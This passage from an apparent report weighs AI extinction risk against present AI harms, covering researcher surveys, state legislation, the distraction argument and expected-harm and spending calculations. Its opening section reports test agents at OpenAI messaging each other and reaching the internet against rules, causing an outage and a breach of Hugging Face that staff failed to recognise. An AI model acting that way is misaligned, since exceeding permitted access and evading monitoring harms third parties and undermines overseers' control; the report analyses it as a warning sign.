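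Richards and colleagues argued that people would get chances to notice danger from AI and intervene. The July incident is only indirect evidence on this, because the chances they described would come during steps towards automated mines and factories rather than during tests inside a software company. But it does show how such a company behaves when there are signs of danger to notice.

OpenAI missed several chances. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The agents caused an outage in early July, but the staff who dealt with it did not understand what the messages and internet access meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents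 were responsible until 20 July.

OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. It also set a rule that staff should stop any activity that triggers the most severe kind of alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures delayed the company's work and cost it money, which is some evidence that a frightening but survivable event can change behaviour.

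The checkpoint therefore failed to stop this attack, but it partly succeeded in prompting precautions against the next one. Prompting precautions is enough only if the next failure is also survivable, and people who prioritize loss of control doubt that it will be.

The incident also exposed a gap in how researchers had planned to monitor the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use. The July agents were part of a test but did real damage outside it, so they fit neither level neatly.

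### What researchers expect

Katja Grace, who found gaps in the argument for extinction, also leads the largest survey of AI researchers on the subject. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran another round in 2024, but researchers still cite the 2023 results most often.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. The question combined extinction with a future in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the answers don't show how many deaths the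 researchers had in mind.

Other questions gave somewhat different results. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers considered the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, and gave an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. On average, they gave good outcomes a 52% chance and bad ones 27%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a question limited to extinction within 100 years. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

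A typical AI researcher in 2023 was hopeful but did not think the danger negligible. This undermines both the claim that only a fringe takes extinction seriously and the claim that most people who understand the technology expect it.

A later panel used a stricter definition of catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

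| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Experts' views of the danger therefore depend greatly on how fast they expect AI to improve.

The same panel expected smaller disasters to be much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The infrastructure errors are close to what Alan Bundy feared. So experts can agree with him about which disaster is most likely and still think extinction is likely enough to worry about.

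Some individual estimates are far higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Evan Hubinger considers the current risk low, and his figure of more than 10% refers to a future without proper safeguards. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, gives no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

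These figures are not directly comparable. Williams's estimate assumes that governments do nothing, while Irving's has no stated condition. Christiano is describing loss of control, which people might survive.

Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a year later the date was 2047. Losing control of AI also depends on what the systems try to do and how well people contain them, so neither date is an estimate of when that would happen.

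### How far to trust the numbers

People who are skilled at building AI are not necessarily skilled at predicting its effects, and even their forecasts of technical progress depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to outperform people at every *task*, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, the date for the same odds was 2116. These dates are almost seventy years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

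The estimates also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their own field. People who attend events about the danger tend to be more pessimistic. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers'. Grace and her colleagues looked for this kind of bias, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of their paper, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

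Organisers can misread their own results too. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked experts what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, then presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

A newer survey avoids some of these problems by asking what should be done. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is useful evidence of concern, but it cannot replace a probability estimate, because someone who puts the risk at 2% might want a slowdown, and so might someone worried mainly about jobs.

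The estimates are good enough to reject confident claims at either extreme, but not to distinguish a 3% risk from a 10% one. Averaging them does not help much when people are answering different questions.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how people will respond to danger. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected earlier warnings to lead to protective rules. Others thought rapid progress would leave too little time. Government action so far gives both views some support. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, but only after Anthropic had released them.

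## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial. This is the distraction argument, the claim that attention to extinction from AI takes attention and money away from harms AI causes now. It is a claim about cause and effect that evidence can support or undermine, though people often discuss it as a question of priorities.

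The distraction argument can mean that the public worries less about present harms, that lawmakers do less about them, or that money and researchers move away from them. If extinction talk distracts the public, people who have heard it should be less concerned about fraud or biased software than similar people who have not. If it distracts lawmakers, bills on present harms should stall while bills on runaway AI pass. If it draws away money and researchers, work on present harms should shrink or grow more slowly. Slower growth is the hardest of these effects to test, because nobody can observe how fast the work would have grown otherwise.

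### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The best evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts the public comes from two political scientists in Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Each of three groups read five headlines with the opening lines of an article. One group's headlines were about existential threats from AI, another's about its immediate harms and the third's about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

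In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

People who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less worried about present harms. In the first experiment they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, though the third experiment did not clearly confirm this. Even after reading about extinction, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

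One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. A real effect as large as the earlier one would probably have appeared there too.

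These experiments are good evidence that hearing about extinction does not make people take job losses or misinformation less seriously. But participants read five headlines once, while critics are complaining about years of news coverage. The experiments also compared these participants with a control group that read nothing, whereas on a front page a story about extinction takes the place of another story. If editors drop an investigation into biased software to make room, readers may never learn about the problem. Rating scales cannot measure the effect of this lost coverage, because a participant can give one danger a high score without lowering the score for the other.

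### What lawmakers have passed

American states have passed far more laws on present harms than on loss of control. By January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*. Maryland later became the thirtieth state with a law on deepfakes in elections, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Most state deepfake laws came after the extinction statement of May 2023. Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025) counts 174 since 2019, 82% of them from 2024 and the first half of 2025. These laws do not guarantee protection, since courts can block them, as a federal judge did with one of California's in October 2024.

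Companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend or partner would, were the busiest subject of state AI legislation in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that 14 companion-chatbot or similar laws had passed by 1 July, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic-controlled states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with such laws, apparently using a narrower definition. Nine of the laws they counted take effect in 2027. The laws typically require operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human and to prepare for users who may harm themselves.

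States also passed 28 laws on data centres in the first half of 2026. For fifteen years such laws had done little except grant tax breaks, but many of the new ones impose costs or oversight. Oklahoma, for example, now requires electricity companies to charge very large users for the costs of serving them.

Far fewer laws address loss of control. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, lists three states with laws on the most advanced models, which lawmakers call frontier models. California and New York require developers to adopt safety plans, assess the gravest risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. Connecticut has only protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. An earlier AEI review of more than 1,000 state AI bills found that states mostly targeted harms they already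 understood, such as fraud and misleading advertising.

California lawmakers have dealt with both subjects at about the same time. The law firm Steptoe dates the state's frontier AI law to 29 September 2025 and its companion-chatbot law to 13 October. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed further bills on chatbots and independent audits in September 2026. The legislature had also passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

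Counting laws is a crude test, since one strong law on frontier models could matter more than ten on deepfakes. The counts show that lawmakers have not abandoned present harms, but lawmakers might have done more about them without the talk of extinction. Discrimination by algorithms seems the most likely of these harms to have been neglected. Babwah Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad protections against it in 2026, and Colorado greatly narrowed the law it had passed in 2024.

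The known reasons for that collapse have little to do with extinction. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that governors had vetoed or derailed earlier, broader bills, including some on bias, because they thought them too onerous for the industry. Federal pressure probably also affected what states chose to regulate. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but exempted laws on child safety and data centres. The exemptions may partly explain the burst of laws on those subjects. The order did not favour laws on extinction risk over laws on present harms, since the Trump administration also opposed state laws on frontier models.

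The strongest suggestion that talk of extinction distracts from present harms comes from Europe, in AlgorithmWatch's account of Ursula von der Leyen's push to weaken the AI Act, but that account does not establish what caused the push.

### The autumn of 2026

The warnings by Coxon and Hubinger in September 2026 drew more attention to extinction than any experiment could. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised one that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as pressing, and the AI-related bill they scheduled for the following week was a narrow one about data centres.

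One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, supported a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" for the lawmaker's own staff to spend time learning about the subject. This is slight evidence that attention in Congress is limited. But the committee could increase that attention, and it could study fraud and chatbots as well as extinction.

On 3 November, eight weeks after Coxon's post, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. Six earlier local votes had also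 gone against data centres.

The voters' reasons were mostly about their surroundings. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, noise and the land the buildings take up. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, 71% of people in an October poll wanted a temporary ban on new data centres. Sherrod Brown, who won the state's Senate race, had called his opponent "the face of data centers".

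Two months of extinction news therefore did not stop people from acting on a present harm. This was much longer exposure than five headlines, but there was no comparison group, and many of the local campaigns had probably begun before September. Some people may have voted against data centres because they feared powerful AI, in which case the warnings helped the campaigns.

Data centres are also an unusually visible problem. A town knows when a company wants to build one nearby, but a woman whose job application was rejected by a biased program may never find out why. If talk of extinction does draw attention away from present harms, it is more likely to do so for harms like hers, which journalists and researchers have to uncover.

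### Where researchers and money go

Research on present harms has grown, though research on safety has grown faster. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research, which Silva defines as work to keep highly capable systems from misbehaving, being misused or escaping control, rose from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%, overtaking ethics research. Ethics research, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between about 5% and 7% of papers, but the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences grew so much.

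Silva nevertheless argues that safety has overshadowed ethics, and some of the findings support a narrower complaint, that safety research pays little attention to social harms. About one in nine safety papers discusses direct harm to society, compared with nearly four in five ethics papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. AI companies' policies on which dangers would trigger extra safeguards have a similar gap. They concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

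Those policies are probably the clearest case in which concern about catastrophe has determined what counts as a danger. But without that concern, the companies might have written no such policies at all, so it may not have displaced rules about discrimination. Silva's category of safety also covers more than extinction. It could include a paper on how to stop chatbots from helping criminals, who are already a problem.

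AI ethics and AI safety researchers seem to be two separate groups, rather than one group that is changing its subject. If researchers were leaving ethics for safety, the two fields should have many people in common, but more than 80% of collaborations stay inside one field or the other, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that 95.4% of 3,555 papers did not engage seriously with the other field, and that only 32 papers were aimed at discrediting it. These studies would not detect the effect of jobs on students, however. A student who might have studied bias could choose safety from the start because it offers more jobs.

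Spending is harder to compare than publications, because there are no reliable totals for the two kinds of work. The claim that money has moved from one to the other is therefore untested. Researchers in both fields complain of too little investment. By contrast, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite an estimate that funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for the year before. Governments and companies that wanted to pay for more research on present harms could take the money from AI development instead of from work on loss of control.

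### The argument taken apart

Swoboda and colleagues give the distraction argument its most careful philosophical treatment. In their reconstruction, it begins by claiming that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate discussion of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
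4. It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The argument then assumes that these effects distract from the harms AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They accept that investment has soared, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it excited investors and made people more worried about extinction. Executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but they have also been prominent in debates about other industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played down the risks.

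They find little evidence that companies consistently direct attention to the future. In early 2024, for example, Google took Gemini's image generator offline because it was producing biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians didn't consistently focus on the future either. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it could burden the state's AI companies.

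Swoboda and colleagues grant that some distraction is possible. Someone worried about present harms might want developers to spend time removing bias from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this useless. But they judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", and suggest that concern about extinction may also draw attention to other risks. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

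Their strongest point is that critics have not shown cause and effect. This is a fair reply to anyone who asserts the distraction argument with confidence, but it does not show that no distraction occurs. Their reconstruction also asks critics to prove too much, because it requires all four effects when any one of them could be enough to distract people. The example of Newsom's veto is out of date, since he signed a frontier law a year later. The chatbot law followed within about two weeks, which supports their conclusion better than the veto did.

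### Talking about risk to avoid rules

A different criticism is more consistent with these findings because it doesn't assume that people forget about present harms. In *The AI distraction machine* (2026), the British policy scholar Geoff Mulgan argues that AI companies talk about risk to avoid binding rules. In his view, they have to say that AI will transform the world to raise money, but if it will, private companies should not be in charge of it. He thinks they use seven tactics to escape this contradiction.

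One tactic, which he calls "amplify", is to issue vague statements about existential risk every few years, which fill the news but lead to no action. Another, "feint", is to call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. The most important is to "block" any institution strong enough to challenge the companies, while welcoming summits, committees and expert panels. He also accuses them of funding ethics centres as a substitute for legislation, making AI sound magical, placing allies in government and threatening to take their investment elsewhere.

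Mulgan supports the charge by noting that about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and that the industry spent more than $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. These figures show that companies have the means to influence lawmakers, but not what they asked for. Testing the charge requires looking at how companies respond when lawmakers propose binding rules. If Mulgan is right, companies would be expected to resist rules on catastrophic risk as well as those on deepfakes and chatbots.

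The industry's collective position mostly fits. In December 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology firms, published a review of state laws on both safety guardrails and chatbots. CCIA (2026) accepted that the laws addressed legitimate concerns, but warned that broad and inconsistent rules would burden companies and hold back innovation. It asked for a single national approach. Congress had been stalled on AI regulation, so overriding the state laws could have left few rules in place. But a company that operates in fifty states has an honest reason to want one set of rules.

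OpenAI opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, while Anthropic publicly supported the milder one he signed in 2025. Anthropic's support is only weak evidence against Mulgan's charge, because the law mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, which is probably little burden for a careful company.

In 2023 Andrew Ng made almost the opposite accusation. According to Fortune (2023), he suggested that many large companies would find it convenient not to compete with freely available models, and hinted that this might lie behind their warnings. Together, Ng's and Mulgan's accusations can explain anything a company does, because support for a law can be read as an attempt to hurt rivals and opposition as an attempt to escape control. It is better to judge a company's motives by how much the rule it supports would cost it. Backing for yearly outside audits, or for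 legal liability when an agent causes damage, would be more convincing than backing for a duty to publish a plan.

The events of September 2026 seem to count against Mulgan's view that talk of extinction is a strategy for avoiding binding rules. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic to issue his warning, and it encouraged proposals to ban superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues argue more generally that a company that frightens policymakers risks more regulation. But Amodei's proposals that month were mostly voluntary, as Futrelle complained, and many Democrats were already describing AI legislation as a task for 2027.

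If Mulgan is right that companies are resisting binding rules of every kind, people who want protection from biased software and people who want protection from runaway AI face the same opponents, and neither group would gain much by persuading the other to be quiet.

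## How the two risks can be ranked

A government ranks the two dangers in practice when it sets its budget, though some researchers call ranking them a mistake. It could start with the bigger danger, the one its money would reduce most, or the one that will arrive first, and these methods can produce different rankings.

### The size of each danger

The usual way to compare a rare disaster with a common harm is to work out the expected harm of each:

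expected harm = size of the harm × probability that it happens

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people within ten years. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 80,000,000

Suppose also that present AI harms, such as missed diagnoses, kill 10,000 people a year. That makes 100,000 deaths in ten years, so extinction is the larger danger by a factor of 800. The two would be equal if the chance of extinction were

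100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80,000

At any higher probability, extinction is the larger risk. Even people who doubt the danger tend to give figures above this threshold. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, while a worried group put it at 25%. The sceptics' figure covered the period up to 2100, but if every decade carried the same risk, their estimate would still be about ten times the threshold.

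The figure of 80 million is an average, not a forecast. In this example, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies this way and a 1% chance that everybody does. The 100,000 deaths from present harms, by contrast, would happen more or less steadily, and doctors and coroners could count them.

### What the money would change

Spending on the smaller danger can save more lives. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.1%, which makes the expected toll eight million deaths, still 80 times that of present harms. Suppose also that a research programme on controlling advanced AI would cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.0999%, saving 8,000 expected lives. If a programme that tests AI tools in hospitals and improves chatbots' replies to suicidal users could cut deaths from present harms by a fifth for the same money, it would save 20,000.

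The research programme draws level when

chance of extinction × 8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 20,000

which gives a chance of 0.25%. That threshold depends on how effective the research is:

| Share of the extinction risk that the research removes | Chance of extinction above which the research saves more lives |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.025% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25% |

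The dispute is mostly about the probability of extinction, but the ranking depends just as much on how well a remedy would work, and there is even less evidence about that. A remedy could also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

All the other inputs can be disputed too. Nobody keeps a reliable count of deaths caused by AI, so the true figure could be far from 10,000 a year. It could also grow as more people rely on AI. Hospital tests might prevent fewer deaths than their designers hope, and some of the patients might have died anyway.

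The best remedy for an AI risk may not be an AI programme at all. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, divides risk into three parts:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

If somebody uses AI to design a deadly virus, the immediate hazard is the virus. AI makes it easier to design, but if such a virus is possible, somebody might create it a little later without AI. Benthall therefore thinks people who fear this outcome should push just as urgently for public health institutions and for laws that discourage anyone from making such viruses. Better public health would also save people from natural diseases, so it would rank higher in any comparison of lives saved. It would not stop an AI from dominating people without killing them. For that danger, Benthall wants research on how societies resist domination, including how people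 could sabotage a hostile AI's supply of energy and components.

### Which danger can wait

In its 2025 commentary, Brookings ranked the two risks by urgency, partly because research money was getting scarcer and partly because it thought AI capable of threatening humanity was still a long way off. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time.

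The forecast looked less plausible fourteen months later, when Amodei called for a slowdown partly because AI was speeding up its own development. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argued that safety methods may take longer to develop than superintelligence, so even an accurate forecast would not have settled the matter.

### Whether anyone can know the probability

The most serious objection to the whole calculation is that the chance of extinction is unknowable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* by comparing AI with asteroids.

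No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. The risk of extinction from AI can't be estimated this way, because there have been no small extinctions to extrapolate from and the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments behave, which no physical law describes.

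Ranking the two risks therefore depends on judgement, and expert judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained to make accurate predictions. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and the organisers paid them to do so, but few changed their minds.

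Those two medians would lead to opposite decisions in the worked example. If every decade carried the same risk, the AI experts' estimate would be about 0.4% per decade, which is above the 0.25% threshold and favours research on controlling AI. The superforecasters' estimate would be about 0.05%, which is below the threshold and favours the programme against present harms.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a government could not settle the matter by trusting whichever forecasters have the better record on more common events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who differs only in never giving a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, yet the two would look almost identical on everyday questions. Telling them apart with reasonable certainty would take something like a hundred million forecasts under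 one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

They also argue on political grounds that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it should explain to the public any probability it acts on. They therefore want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

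One reader of their essay replied that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. The objection is a strong reason to distrust any precise figure, but a government still has to choose. If the two programmes in the example are the only options, paying for the hospital tests amounts to betting that the chance of extinction is below 0.25%, even if ministers never mention a number.

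Another reader objected that the 0.1% in the example is ambiguous unless somebody specifies how much work on making AI controllable would happen anyway. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to divert it. AI has no comparable starting point, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making products that people want to buy.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposes keeping numbers but separating evidence from ignorance. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower fraction, one in six, the "belief" in a star and the upper fraction, four in six, its "plausibility". Someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three, since one of the three visible sides has a star, but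 that answer wouldn't show that the other three sides are unknown.

In the same way, two experts could both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and mean different things. One might have solid evidence, a quarter of it pointing towards catastrophe and the rest against. The other might have almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. The second expert gives a government a much better reason to pay for research into the danger before deciding on anything drastic. But reporting uncertainty this way does not settle which programme to fund. A government that went by the second expert's belief would pay for the hospital tests, while one that went by plausibility would pay for the research on control.

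### Whether future people decide the result

The example counts only the eight billion people alive now, so it does not depend on counting everyone who might ever live, as critics sometimes suspect arguments for prioritising extinction do. If the calculation also included 92 billion people who would otherwise be born, the threshold for the research programme would fall from 0.25% to 0.02%. With trillions, almost any chance of extinction would outweigh every present harm, and this is the version of the argument that invites comparison with Pascal's wager.

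Longtermism is the view that people today should give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. Shulman and Thornley point out that one prominent longtermist argument would require governments to reduce existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on this argument. They also think governments don't need the argument, because the cost-benefit analysis used for other policies already implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

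### What an economist would spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, does such an analysis for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a risk of death of about 0.3%. Americans limited their economic activity in response and gave up about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP). Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. Jones uses the 4% figure to show what people will sacrifice to avoid such a risk, and does not claim that it was the right amount to give up.

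American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spending would not remove the whole risk, however, so Jones derives a formula that includes how well the money works:

share of income spent on reducing the risk ÷ share left for everything else = effectiveness × risk × value of life

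Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the $10 million expressed as a multiple of what the average American consumes in a year, which comes to about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

so it would be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP.

Jones's full model allows the effectiveness of spending to change as spending rises. In the main version, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. This calculation leaves out future generations. Including one the same size as today's population would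 raise the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP a year.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including a risk of anywhere from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%, which for the United States is nearly $300 billion a year. But in 33% it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or the money did too little to reduce it. In the main version of the model, changing only the risk, from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the best amount from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

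The weakest part of the estimate is how much spending would reduce the risk. Jones had no data on this, so the model uses a wide range of assumed values. The large percentages are best read as results of those assumptions rather than as a recommended budget. It is more secure to conclude that a risk of around 1% could justify very large sums, even if future generations are not counted, provided there is something effective to spend the money on.

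Jones also weighs the risk of extinction against ordinary consumption, such as holidays and cars, rather than against present AI harms, so the estimate cannot show which of the two risks should come first. It may show, however, that there is less need to choose between them than there seems. At $10 million a life, the research programme in the earlier example would be worth up to $80 billion and the programme against present harms up to $200 billion. If each programme cost less than these amounts, a country should pay for both. It would have to rank them only if something else limited the budget, such as a finance ministry's ceiling or a shortage of qualified researchers.

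### What a count of deaths leaves out

A rigged election or a flood of fakes that leaves people unable to trust anything they see may not kill anyone. An example that counts only deaths therefore gives these harms no weight, although they are a large part of what worries people about AI manipulation.

Some of the missing harms are easy to add. At $10 million a life, the $893 million that Americans reported losing to AI-related fraud in 2025 is equivalent to about 89 deaths, which hardly changes the result. Damage to democracy is much harder to include because it has no agreed price. Someone who thought a programme against deepfakes would protect free elections could reasonably prefer it to the other two programmes even if it saved no lives.

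Adding democracy to the calculation does not necessarily favour work on present harms, though, because extinction would end democracy too. A death count also leaves out much of what people fear from loss of control, since it would be zero if AI systems permanently took power from humanity but kept everybody alive and comfortable.

A related objection is that irreversible harms deserve extra weight, because humanity would get no second chance. A government could reflect this by counting each death from extinction twice, which would halve the threshold in the example to 0.125%. However, the choice of two is arbitrary, and every death is irreversible for the person who dies. Extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths largely because no more people will be born, so including future generations and then adding a weight for irreversibility may count the same loss twice. Other harms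 might also be permanent, since a ruler who used AI propaganda to take power might never lose it.

### How institutions list the two risks

Official comparisons of these risks rely more on expert opinion than on expected harm. Leaders and experts from business, universities, governments and charities assessed 33 global risks for the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026*. They chose the one most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026 and rated how severe each would be over two years and over ten.

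| Risk | Chosen as likeliest crisis of 2026 | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 4% | 30th | 5th |

The adverse outcomes of AI rose further between the two-year and ten-year lists than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents thought of these outcomes as distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation and war.

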